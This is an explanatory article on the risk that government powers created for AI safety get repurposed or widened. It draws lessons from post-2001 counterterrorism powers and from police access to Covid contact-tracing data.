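# Repurposing and mission creep of powers granted for AI safety

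## What does it mean for an AI safety power to be repurposed?

An AI safety power is a legal authority whose stated purpose is to prevent serious harm from AI systems. A law that requires developers to report dangerous incidents creates such a power, as would a law that let a minister order a model offline. Legislators aim these powers mainly at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which a few companies build. The harms they want to prevent include large cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and systems that escape human control.

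Some people who take those harms seriously still distrust the powers. An official who can hold back a model because it might help someone build a weapon can also hold it back because its answers embarrass the government, or because a favoured competitor needs time to catch up. The seriousness of this worry depends partly on how often powers are repurposed in this way, and counting cases requires a definition of repurposing.

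### Repurposing, mission creep and function creep

Repurposing means using a power or a body of data for something other than the purpose that justified it. It can happen quickly, whereas mission creep is the gradual widening of a power's aims, targets or users after a government acquires it. An office that starts by testing whether AI models can help people make bioweapons, then expands to hacking, fraud and eventually election rumours, has undergone mission creep, even if each addition seemed sensible at the time. Function creep is the same gradual widening in a technology or a body of data.

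Of these terms, function creep has the most careful definition. In *The concept of function creep*, the law scholar Koops (2021) noted that hundreds of publications a year used the phrase but no one had written a paper on what it meant. He defined it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". The key word is "transformative", which means that the system changes in kind. A police database changes in kind when immigration officers begin to search it, but not when it only doubles in size. "Imperceptibly" means that the change usually happens in steps too small to start an argument, and "contestable" means that people can reasonably dispute the change and some may defend it.

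Koops points out that the word "creep" suggests slowness and stealth, so anyone who uses it is already complaining. He thinks the complaint is useful because it draws attention to a qualitative change in what looked like steady growth, and because it is a way to demand the debate that was avoided by moving in small steps.

Koops wrote his definition for data-processing systems, and it fits a database of incident reports better than an order to shut a model down. The concept of "control creep" fits state powers better. Innes (2001) used the term in *Control Creep*, written two months after the attacks of 11 September, to describe how means of social control spread into new parts of life in response to vague fears about security. Later criminologists combined this idea with the one discussed in *Creep and normalisation*, that extraordinary powers come to seem ordinary through use.

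An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objects to the standard definitions, including Koops's. It argues that writers regularly treat function creep as an exception, when algorithmic systems take on new functions so easily that repurposing is how they normally work. This objection is strong for data that officials gather under an AI safety power, because once they hold the data they can search it for anything. It is weaker for the power itself, because a statute can list the permitted uses and a court can hold officials to that list.

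### Four routes to another purpose

An AI safety power can end up serving another purpose if it is used illegally, worded loosely, amended, or copied abroad. The following cases are invented.

Suppose a statute lets a minister suspend any model that poses an imminent risk of mass casualties. Two weeks before an election, the minister suspends a popular chatbot that has been giving unflattering answers about the government, and signs a certificate of biological risk that no scientist in the ministry will endorse. The suspension breaks the law, so the developer can challenge it in court and ought to win, though the ruling may come after the election.

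Now suppose the same statute lets the minister suspend a model "in the interests of public safety and national resilience". The minister tells a developer that its new model will stay suspended until the company agrees to build its next data centre in a depressed region. The minister can plausibly claim that the wording allows this. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues more generally that when a company needs approval before it can release a model and earn revenue from it, an administration can extract concessions, and early concessions that serve the public may give way to ones that restrict speech.

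Executive Order 14409, which Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who receive a powerful model early (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The order contains no criteria for choosing them, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that such provisions could be used against companies in conflict with the administration (*Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Tom's Hardware).

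Repurposing a power by amending the law is more open. For example, a legislature might require developers to send a safety office the logs of any conversation in which a model gave dangerous help. Three years later, after a notorious kidnapping, it might vote to let the police search those logs for evidence of any crime. Both steps are lawful and public, but critics could still object to the sequence, because the legislature might never have agreed to a police database of private conversations if someone had proposed it in one step.

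Finally, a democracy passes a carefully drafted law that lets a regulator withdraw models that cause "serious harm". A neighbouring government translates it almost word for word, adds insults to the head of state to the list of serious harms, and cites the original when foreigners object. Nothing has changed in the first country, whose parliament cannot repeal the copy.

The distinction affects which remedies work. A court can strike down an illegal use, and tighter drafting can prevent a use that loose wording would allow, but neither stops a legislature from changing the law later, let alone a foreign legislature. The distinction also affects what counts as evidence, because a minister breaking a law tells us little about whether parliaments tend to widen their laws.

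### Two directions

In all four invented cases, a power granted for AI safety is later used for something else. Officials also do the reverse, taking a power that legislators created for other purposes, such as export control or military procurement, and applying it to an AI company. People often treat the two as the same in public debate, and most of the evidence so far concerns existing powers applied to AI.

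The best-known American cases both involve the AI company Anthropic. Early in 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which lets a US agency exclude a supplier's products from its contracts on security grounds. The designation followed a contract dispute over limits on military use of the company's models (Ryan, 2026, *When the Guardrails Come Off*). The Pentagon presents it as a security finding, while Anthropic calls it unlawful retaliation for protected speech in a lawsuit. In June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of the company's models, Fable and Mythos, which ended public access to them, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. That month Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter described a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in particular companies without clear rules.

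Neither case shows an AI safety power being repurposed, because neither power was granted for AI safety. The export controls may even have served AI safety. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank and severe critic of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

These cases still bear on AI safety powers because the officials who would hold a new power are the ones who now hold the old ones, and they would face the same companies. What they have asked for under export or procurement law is some guide to what they would ask for under an AI statute, and the courts' responses are a guide to what courts would allow. Dedicated AI safety powers are so few and so new that even if none had been repurposed, that would prove very little.

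How far the inference extends is disputed. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. On that view, officials improvise with old statutes because they lack a proper one, so Congress should write it. A sceptic can answer that officials who stretch an old power will also stretch a new one. The existing cases cannot settle this because they involve broad laws that Congress wrote for other problems, which provide little evidence of how officials would behave under a narrow law written for AI safety.

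*Position* (2026), a paper warning that techniques for steering a model's behaviour can serve censors, considers the objection that a government bent on censorship has other means, such as banning a model from its territory. Officials could also commit most abuses of an AI safety power by other means, so a new power makes things worse only to the extent that it is easier to use, less visible or harder to challenge than what they already have.

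### Which powers exist

At the end of 2026 the list of AI safety powers in force is shorter than the argument about them might suggest.

No American federal statute creates a shutdown power specifically for AI. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat quoted in thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, complained that no federal agency had clear authority to step in when something went wrong. Proposals such as the AI Kill Switch Act are in circulation. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for mandatory kill switches, but expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

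Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. Articles 91 to 93 let it demand documents, evaluate a model, and call on the provider to fix, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 backs these powers with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall covers only the European market, so the model can keep running elsewhere, but it is closer to a shutdown order than anything in American AI law. It is also the clearest example of a market restriction that legislators designed for AI. The US government has to rely on export control law to restrict the market, just as it relies on procurement law for security designations.

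Pre-release approval is harder to classify. China has it, and the James Madison Institute notes that the government there can veto AI products and what they are allowed to say. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 sets up a formally voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to help decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. Section 3(c) provides that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Just Security, a legal journal, argued that the president could not have created a mandatory scheme without an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and that courts would quickly have stopped him.

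Critics on both left and right think the government's practice has gone beyond the order's text. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the order a de facto involuntary preapproval regime within weeks of its signing. The Center for American Progress argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone. The export controls on Anthropic came ten days after the order. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying it did so at the government's request, and in July the administration reportedly cleared a broad release.

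That is an inference about pressure. OpenAI agreed to a request, and the government may have had good security reasons for making it. What matters is whether a developer could refuse without paying for it, and outsiders have little to go on. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August, and on 13 October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models it covered, because nobody had published it. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent witnesses.)

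Reporting duties are the most developed part of American AI safety law, and they come from the states. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Both require the largest developers to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, but neither is a licensing law. Illinois' SB 315 is another of these state measures. Ryan cautions that disclosure under such laws lasts only as long as the institutions that receive it.

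The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create federal duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the original text would have barred new state obligations in those areas, but in November Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed letting stronger state laws stand. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her Republican co-author had not endorsed the changes.

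The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, creates no legal power. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies promise technical controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it names no common auditor or testing method. The accord gives officials little to repurpose unless the government starts to penalise companies that fall short, which would raise the same doubts as the "voluntary" review.

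### Five questions to ask of a case

The same questions can be put to any episode, whichever government or company is involved:

1. What was the stated purpose of the power?
2. What did officials actually use it for?
3. Did the text permit that use?
4. Who benefited?
5. Did anyone reverse it?

A hypothetical from the Center for American Progress illustrates repurposing. Before an election, the administration accepts the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model and turns down the Democratic National Committee. The think tank does not claim that this has happened, and the analysis would be the same if a Democratic president favored the Democrats. The executive order's stated purpose for early access is secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure, but here the access gives the Republicans a campaign advantage. The order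 sets no criteria for choosing partners, so it does not clearly forbid this use, and the problem is probably loose wording. Reversal looks unlikely because the selection could stay secret until after the vote, and section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, denies outsiders any right to sue based on the order itself.

Real cases are messier, partly because a power can have several stated purposes. Those of Executive Order 14409 include security, innovation and America's "global AI dominance". An official who used the order to help American companies against foreign ones would be pursuing industrial policy, but would still be acting within its stated purposes. The broader the purpose clause, the fewer uses count as repurposing, which is one reason to read the clause before looking at anyone's conduct.

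Any restriction on one developer helps its competitors, whatever the motive, so a competitor's gain is a reason to look further but doesn't by itself show that a power was repurposed. Whether an order was later reversed is better evidence about the safeguards than about the motive. The speed of the reversal matters too, because a company about to release a model would be affected very differently by an order that a court lifts after a week than by one it lifts after two years.

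## What became of the counterterrorism powers created after 2001?

AI safety powers are too new to have a long record, but counterterrorism powers have one. After 11 September 2001 and later attacks, the American, British and French governments took new powers or made more use of existing ones. Courts and official statisticians have since documented a good deal of how police and intelligence agencies used them. Much of that use had little to do with terrorism, although legislators and judges later stopped some of it.

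### Secret searches

Police who search a house under a warrant normally tell the occupant. Section 213 of the USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed less than seven weeks after the September 11 attacks, lets a judge authorise a secret search and delay the notice in an investigation of any federal crime. Witmer-Rich (2014) explains in *The Rapid Rise of Delayed Notice Searches* that officers can sometimes take evidence too, and that they often disguise the seizure as a burglary, perhaps by a rival drug gang.

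In 2004 James Comey, then deputy attorney general, told the Senate that the delayed-notice searches allowed by section 213 were vital to "detecting and incapacitating terrorists before they are able to strike". Congress later required judges to report every application for such a search, and most of the reported applications have been in drug cases.

| Fiscal year | Warrants granted | Drug cases | Terrorism cases |
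|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 419 | 300 | 6 |
| 2008 | 760 | 474 | 3 |
| 2009 | 1,145 | 844 | 6 |
| 2010 | 2,379 | 1,764 | 21 |
| 2011 | 3,733 | 2,693 | 11 |
| 2012 | 5,601 | 4,321 | 34 |
| 2013 | 6,471 | 5,191 | 39 |

The figures up to 2012 come from Witmer-Rich, and those for 2013 come from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Applications for Delayed-Notice Search Warrants and Extensions*. The two case columns for 2013 count requests, and judges denied only nine of them.

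The best-known statistic about section 213 is that only 51 of 11,129 requests in fiscal 2013 concerned terrorism. It is correct, but the total includes 4,649 requests to extend the delay on an existing warrant. Without the extensions, terrorism accounted for 39 of 6,480 requests, or 0.6%. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, cited the larger total as proof that the government had demanded a counterterrorism tool and used it for something else.

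Use of delayed-notice warrants kept growing for some years after that. Judges received 19,478 warrant requests in fiscal 2020, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2020*. The number fell to 18,229 in the 2022 report and 16,987 in the 2023 one. Drug offences made up 71% or 72% of warrants in each of those years.

Despite this growth, Witmer-Rich thinks it far from clear that secret entries have become more common. Congress wanted to know how often officers secretly entered homes and businesses, but he points out that the reports probably also include warrants to track a phone, follow a car by GPS or read someone's email. Investigators used to do some of these things without a warrant, so part of the increase may reflect more supervision by judges.

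The section 213 reports show that the power became mainly a drug-enforcement tool, but the small terrorism share doesn't measure how often terrorism investigators search in secret. Investigators who suspect a foreign terrorist group can often search in secret under a different law, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), and those searches do not appear in the reports.

### "The purpose" and "a significant purpose"

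Under FISA, passed in 1978, officials normally need an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, to wiretap someone in the United States or search their home. They must show probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. An ordinary criminal warrant requires probable cause to expect evidence of a crime, which is sometimes harder to show.

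Prosecutors could be tempted to use FISA to get around the rules for criminal investigations. The original law guarded against this by making officials certify that foreign intelligence was "the purpose" of the surveillance. Courts read this to mean the primary purpose, and the Justice Department restricted contact between intelligence investigators and prosecutors so that no judge would conclude that prosecutors were in charge. Officials called this separation "the wall".

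Section 218 of the Patriot Act changed "the purpose" to "a significant purpose". Suppose the FBI suspects a man of raising money for a foreign terrorist group and mainly wants to put him in prison. A judge might have refused the order under the old test, but the new test lets the FBI get an order if it also has a real interest in learning about the group. It also lets prosecutors advise on the investigation from the beginning.

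The surveillance court tried to keep some of the separation between intelligence and criminal investigations in 2002, but an appeal court overruled it that November in *In re Sealed Case*. The appeal judges accepted that prosecution could be the main aim of surveillance under FISA, but held that the government could not use FISA solely to gather evidence of past crimes for a prosecution, or to investigate ordinary crimes unconnected with foreign intelligence.

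There was a serious case for the change. The 9/11 Commission found that FBI staff had misunderstood the rules on sharing information and had kept intelligence from criminal investigators who were looking for one of the future hijackers. There is also no sign in the official counts that FISA has replaced the ordinary warrant. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, estimates that there were 606 targets in 2025 under the parts of FISA that require an individual order. Of these, 49 were "U.S. persons" (citizens, permanent residents and some organisations). The government gave notice in six criminal proceedings that year that it meant to use certain FISA information. That count would miss a case in which surveillance supplied a tip and the police then gathered the evidence some other way.

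### Searching foreigners' data for Americans

Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, allows surveillance without individual court orders. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify, for up to a year, the categories of intelligence they want, such as counterterrorism or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The surveillance court reviews the categories and the rules for handling the data. Analysts then choose the targets, who must be foreigners outside the United States, and collect the communications of accounts the targets use. The estimated number of targets rose from 268,590 in 2023 to 349,823 in 2025.

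The government may not target Americans under section 702. But when an American emails a target, the government collects that email and may store it in a database. An analyst can then search the database for the American's name or address. ODNI describes such a query as a basic step in examining data the government already holds lawfully, and says it can clear an innocent person or identify the victim of a cyberattack. Civil-liberties groups object that these searches let the government read an American's messages without the warrant it would have needed to collect them directly.

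The objection is strongest for the FBI, which is both an intelligence agency and a police force. Until 2024 its staff could search the data even when they were only looking for evidence of ordinary crime. This fits Koops's definition of function creep fairly well, since a system for watching foreigners abroad had become a way to look up people in the United States. But the FBI can search only part of the collection, because it receives data only on targets relevant to its full national security investigations. These were about 3% of all targets in 2025.

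FBI staff also broke existing search rules. In an April 2022 opinion, which the government released a year later, the surveillance court described a long series of improper searches. Press reports put the total at about 278,000 over several years. The searches covered people arrested during the 2020 racial-justice protests and people suspected of taking part in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. One analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign on suspicion of foreign influence. Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms were connected closely enough to foreign influence to justify a search.

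The number of searches has since collapsed. A government fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, gives these totals for FBI queries about U.S. persons:

| Year | FBI queries about U.S. persons |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The number of searches fell 94% from 2022 to 2025, despite rising in the last year. (The FBI's reporting years run from December to November.) It had already halved before Congress changed the law in April 2024, so the new law cannot explain the whole drop. ODNI attributes the low recent figures largely to technical and policy controls and to FBI staff being careful to follow the new law. When the 2023 figure came out, an official told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that it reflected the FBI's efforts to change its processes but that he "wouldn't draw any conclusions beyond that". He was right to be cautious,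 because the figure does not measure how many searches were justified.

The 2024 law, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, bans FBI queries of section 702 data made only to find evidence of a crime. It makes exceptions for threats of death or serious injury, and for material that the government must preserve or hand over in litigation. The FBI made 1,081 crime-only queries about U.S. persons in the 2025 reporting year, all under the litigation exception, which includes searches for evidence that might help a defendant. ODNI also reports that between 2023 and 2025 the FBI opened no criminal investigations outside national security into U.S. persons based on section 702 data.

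The same law widened what the agencies may collect by adding international trafficking in opioids, cocaine and other drugs behind overdose deaths to the definition of foreign intelligence. The surveillance court rejected the first application to collect on this ground in February 2025 because it wanted the CIA's and NSA's rules to include a stricter standard for information about Americans. It approved an amended version in April. Only those two agencies may acquire data under the drugs certification for their own use, so the FBI hasn't gained a new drug database. But Congress has extended the power to another problem, and it could widen the definition again.

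### School places, protesters and an Icelandic bank

The British cases that people usually cite as abuses of anti-terror law involve three different statutes, two of them older than the September attacks.

Parliament passed the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act in 2000 to regulate covert surveillance by public bodies. Local councils could use it to prevent or detect crime or to prevent disorder, even without a link to terrorism. In 2008 officials at Poole Borough Council in Dorset secretly watched Jenny Paton, her partner and their children for about three weeks because they suspected the family had given a false address to get a child into a popular school. The council had a legitimate interest in stopping parents from cheating others out of school places, but the family lived in the catchment area. In 2010 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance,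 ruled that the council had acted unlawfully.

Section 44 of the Terrorism Act 2000 let a senior police officer designate an area in which constables could stop and search people without suspecting them of anything, if the officer considered this "expedient" for preventing terrorism. The Metropolitan Police continuously renewed a designation covering all of Greater London for years. In September 2003, officers used the power near an arms fair in the Docklands to search Kevin Gillan, a student on his way to protest, and Pennie Quinton, a journalist who had come to film.

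British courts upheld the searches, but in January 2010 the European Court of Human Rights held in *Gillan and Quinton v United Kingdom* that the power violated the right to private life because the law placed too few limits on it. Home Office figures for 2009/10 show more than 100,000 section 44 searches and about 500 arrests, none of them for terrorism offences. The searches may have deterred some attackers, which arrest figures cannot measure, but the court's objection did not depend on the number of arrests. Officers did not have to give a reason for choosing whom to search, so it was very hard to prove that a search was improper.

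In the third case, the British Treasury used the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 to freeze the UK assets of Landsbanki in October 2008, as Iceland's banks failed. Landsbanki's Icesave accounts held the savings of around 300,000 people in Britain. The Act lets the Treasury freeze assets, without any suspicion of terrorism, when it reasonably believes that a foreign government or a person resident abroad is likely to act to the detriment of the UK economy. Ministers feared that money would leave for Iceland and that British creditors would lose out. They may have overreacted, and many Icelanders were furious that Britain had treated them like terrorists. The Treasury lifted the freeze in June 2009.

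The other two powers shrank. The home secretary, Theresa May, stopped suspicionless section 44 searches of individuals in July 2010, and the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 repealed the power. Under its replacement, a senior officer can designate an area for suspicionless searches only if the officer reasonably suspects that an act of terrorism will take place and considers the designation necessary. Each designation can last no more than 14 days. Police first used the new power in 2017, after a bomb partly exploded on a train at Parsons Green in London.

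The 2012 Act also required councils to get a magistrate's approval for covert surveillance. A separate order that year limited most such surveillance by councils to offences that carry at least six months in prison, which largely ruled out a repeat of the Poole operation. The government had campaigned on civil liberties before it took office, so the election contributed to the rollback, as did the courts.

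### France's state of emergency

On the night of the November 2015 Paris attacks, the French government declared a state of emergency under a 1955 law passed during the Algerian war. A week later parliament extended the emergency and amended the law to let the interior minister confine people to a particular place if there were serious reasons to think their behaviour threatened "security and public order".

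Paris was due to host the COP21 climate conference at the end of the month. Shortly before it opened, the minister ordered at least two dozen environmental activists to stay in their home towns and report to the police until the conference closed. He argued, without accusing them of terrorism, that they might take part in violent protests and that the police could not spare officers from guarding against another attack.

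France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, upheld the orders in December 2015. It held that the threat an individual posed could differ in kind from the threat that had led to the emergency. Its reasoning has some force, because a riot would have drawn police away from other duties. But almost any large gathering does that, so the argument would let a government restrict many protests during an unrelated emergency.

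France's emergency lasted until 1 November 2017, when a new law carried several of its measures into ordinary law. Officials can now close places of worship, set up security perimeters, restrict where a suspect may go and, with a judge's permission, search homes. Parliament later made these measures permanent by removing their end date. The 2017 law is narrower than the emergency in that officials may use these powers only to prevent terrorism. To restrict someone's movements, they must also point to a connection with terrorism, such as regular contact with people who support it. The emergency's looser wording had allowed its most criticised use, against the climate activists, which the minister could hardly have justified under the 2017 law.

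### Did legislators agree to this?

Defenders of these laws can fairly reply to complaints about repurposing that legislators authorised most of the ordinary uses and sometimes expected them. The Patriot Act's official title includes the aim "to enhance law enforcement investigatory tools". Senator Orrin Hatch told colleagues in 2001 that police across the country already carried out delayed-notice searches and that section 213 merely put the practice into statute. Even *FBI's Use Of 'Sneak And Peek' Warrants Still Steadily Increasing* (2014), a hostile article on the technology news site Techdirt, acknowledges that such warrants existed before the Act.

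Opponents in Congress objected that the bill reached beyond terrorism. Representative Jerrold Nadler, whose New York district included the World Trade Center, accepted that police might sometimes have reason to delay notice of a search but objected to allowing it in all criminal investigations. "What does that have to do with terrorism?" he asked. Representative Bobby Scott said that a bill limited to terrorism could have passed weeks earlier without much discussion. Congress knew or could have known what it was voting for, and by the strict definition a drug search under section 213 is not repurposing.

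The reply is weaker as an explanation of why the power exists. In 2000, a methamphetamine bill before Congress included a provision for delayed-notice searches, which legislators removed after objections. A year later they passed a similar provision in a bill that the attorney general was promoting as a way to stop terrorist organisations before they struck again. Hatch's claim about existing practice was also only partly right. Witmer-Rich shows that federal appeal courts disagreed about how strong a reason police needed to delay notice, and that Congress chose a looser standard over the strictest one. The drug searches were lawful, but the argument that won the vote was about stopping terrorism. The same dispute would arise if a government defended an AI bill by citing bioweapons but the bill covered any "serious harm".

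Prior authorisation does not excuse everything. Poole's officials and the FBI analyst who searched for campaign donors broke existing rules. The London police acted within section 44 as Parliament had written it, so the European court found fault with the law itself. Better training or discipline might have prevented the Poole surveillance and the donor searches, but the officers at the arms fair could have followed their instructions and still searched a student on his way to a protest.

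## What happens to data that was collected for safety or public health?

Many AI safety powers will create records long before they lead to a shutdown order. Regulators will hold incident reports and test results, and companies will hold customers' identity details and conversations. The FBI's searches of section 702 data show that officials can use a database in ways its creators did not advertise. The Covid-19 pandemic is a closer parallel, because governments gathered data in a hurry for a purpose most people accepted, and several promised to use it for nothing else.

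### Singapore's promise

Singapore's TraceTogether app used Bluetooth to record which other users had been nearby. The record stayed encrypted on the owner's phone for 25 days, and the health ministry received it only if the owner tested positive. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, assured Parliament on 5 June 2020 that the data was "only used for contact tracing" (*TraceTogether Programme*). About 1.5 million people had voluntarily downloaded the app by then.

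Seven months later, a member of Parliament asked whether the police could use the data. Tan (2021) replied in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* that they could, because the Criminal Procedure Code let them obtain any data for a criminal investigation. The police had already asked for it in a murder case.

The next day Balakrishnan (2021), in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, explained that section 20 of the code allowed police to make someone hand over a phone, or the small Bluetooth token the government gave out as an alternative. "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier," he said. He also defended the access, arguing that police could already demand phone and bank records despite the privacy laws that cover them. He thought it unreasonable to put any class of data out of reach when lives were at stake.

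That is a decent argument for using the data to solve a murder, but it does not excuse the promise. People had joined because of an assurance that was wrong when the minister gave it. The opposition politician Sylvia Lim (2021) told Parliament that the government could have avoided the controversy by being clear from the start, and asked why it had taken months to correct the record.

The government issued what Fortune (2021) called a rare apology, then wrote police access into law. The act, passed by Parliament in February 2021, lets police use the data only to investigate seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping, rape and drug offences that carry the death penalty. *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, 2021) states that these limits apply regardless of any other statute and that an official who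 misuses the data can go to prison for two years. The Ministry of Home Affairs (2021) confirmed that police investigating these crimes may demand data from anyone, including witnesses.

So the law abandoned the original promise, but it also removed most of the access that the police turned out to have already had. They seem to have used what remained sparingly. In April 2022 the home affairs minister, Shanmugam, reported in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* (2022) that the police had only ever made one request, for a murder in May 2020.

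Fortune reported that public support for the app suffered. But the share of residents who had the app or a token rose from 78% in early January 2021 to more than 80% by 1 February, although that figure does not measure how many kept it switched on.

Singapore deleted its TraceTogether and SafeEntry data by February 2024, except for the records from the murder case. According to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), the police will keep those records indefinitely because someone may challenge the conviction years from now. This is a good reason, but the records were designed to last only 25 days.

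### A racetrack in Perth

Western Australia made the same mistake with more revealing data. Its SafeWA app, launched on 25 November 2020, recorded users' names, phone numbers and the times they entered venues. The government said it would keep the records for 28 days and use them only for contact tracing. From 5 December many venues had to take visitors' details, and anyone who refused to give them risked a year in prison or a fine of A$50,000.

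A week after check-ins became compulsory, a gunman killed a former motorcycle-gang leader at a Perth racetrack. According to *When Trust Fails Purpose* (Morris and Bunn, 2023), police obtained an order for SafeWA's records two days after the killing, and by 23 December they had the details of 1,639 check-ins at the track. By late May 2021 they had asked for SafeWA data seven times, once over an assault that left someone with a cut lip. They received data three times, covering more than 2,400 people.

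None of this was illegal. The health department would have committed an offence if it had refused the orders without a reasonable excuse. Christopher Dawson, who signed the direction making check-ins compulsory, was also the state's police commissioner, yet Morris and Bunn find little sign that anyone had considered how the system would interact with existing law.

In March 2021 the head of Western Australia's health department warned the police that their access to Covid check-in data could damage public confidence. iTnews' *WA Police refused request to stop accessing Covid check-in app data* reported that the government asked the police to stop and they declined. In June the government rushed through a law that closed the records to ordinary criminal investigations, and the public learned what had happened only then. Nobody outside the investigation knows whether the racetrack data helped,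 because the killer pleaded guilty and the evidence was never presented at a trial.

Public health records can end up in a police investigation without anyone acting in bad faith. A health department needs to know who was at a racetrack only while one of them might be infectious, but a detective can use the list for as long as it exists. Finding 1,639 potential witnesses by knocking on doors would take weeks, whereas an order to the health department takes some paperwork. The general law of evidence applies to these records unless the legislature has exempted them, which a press release cannot do.

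### Making other uses a crime

Australia's federal government had already taken a different approach when it launched its own app, COVIDSafe, in April 2020. It issued a legal order that restricted the data to contact tracing and overrode every other Australian law. In May, Parliament replaced the order with a statute that let officials use the data for contact tracing, running the app and investigating breaches of the rules. Almost any other use was a crime.

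No misuse of COVIDSafe data is known. The inspector-general who oversees Australia's intelligence agencies found that they had collected some of the data incidentally, which the law allowed, but had not targeted or decrypted it, according to InnovationAus. An audit by the privacy regulator, the OAIC, found that the agencies running the data store were complying with the rules on handling it, but identified four medium and two low privacy risks. Government News' *COVIDSafe privacy reporting ends with a whimper* reports that the regulator received no complaints in its last six months of oversight.

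The law probably helped, but COVIDSafe was a weak test of it because the app did not collect the kind of data that investigators badly want. It recorded who had been near whom but not where, and in late 2020 it had yet to find a new contact outside New South Wales, according to Sadler, in *OAIC reports just 11 COVIDSafe privacy complaints*. SafeWA's data would have been far more useful to police.

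A legal ban in Germany did not stop police from using contact-tracing data in an investigation. Restaurants there used an app called Luca to log their guests, and federal law allowed the use of such data only for contact tracing. In November 2021 a man was found with fatal head injuries outside a restaurant in Mainz. Police and prosecutors asked the local health office for the guest data, the office obtained it from the app's operator, and officers questioned 21 people. The state's data protection commissioner wrote in LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft* (2022) that the law was clear, and the authorities involved admitted that they had acted unlawfully.

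More senior prosecutors then reviewed the case and decided that the access had been lawful after all. According to the Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz's *Sitzung des Rechtsausschusses des Landtags Rheinland-Pfalz am 24. März 2022* (2022), the state's justice minister reported this to legislators in March 2022 but would explain the reasoning only in a closed session. The same prosecutors approved the use of paper guest lists in three other investigations, two into attempted manslaughter and one into gang theft, because they thought the seriousness of the crimes outweighed the guests' privacy. They objected only to using a guest's contact slip to identify a man who had sexually insulted a waitress.

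Luca's developers said they often received requests from law enforcement and routinely turned them down (DW, *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app*, 2022). The Mainz request succeeded because it went through a health office that was entitled to ask for the data.

### Tax records and deportation

The pandemic apps no longer operate, but the same conflict has arisen over tax records, a much larger and older body of data. Many immigrants without legal status pay American income tax and give the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) their home address to do so. Congress made tax information confidential in 1976, after the Nixon White House had tried to use it against political enemies, but one of the law's exceptions lets the IRS share certain information with federal agencies for criminal investigations unrelated to tax.

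In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security agreed to use that exception to give addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The government argued that some of the people it sought were suspected of crimes, such as staying in the country after a final removal order, and that Congress had expressly allowed disclosure for this purpose. Opponents replied that deportation is mostly a civil process, and that ICE wanted the addresses to find people rather than to prosecute them. That summer ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS matched around 47,000 of them.

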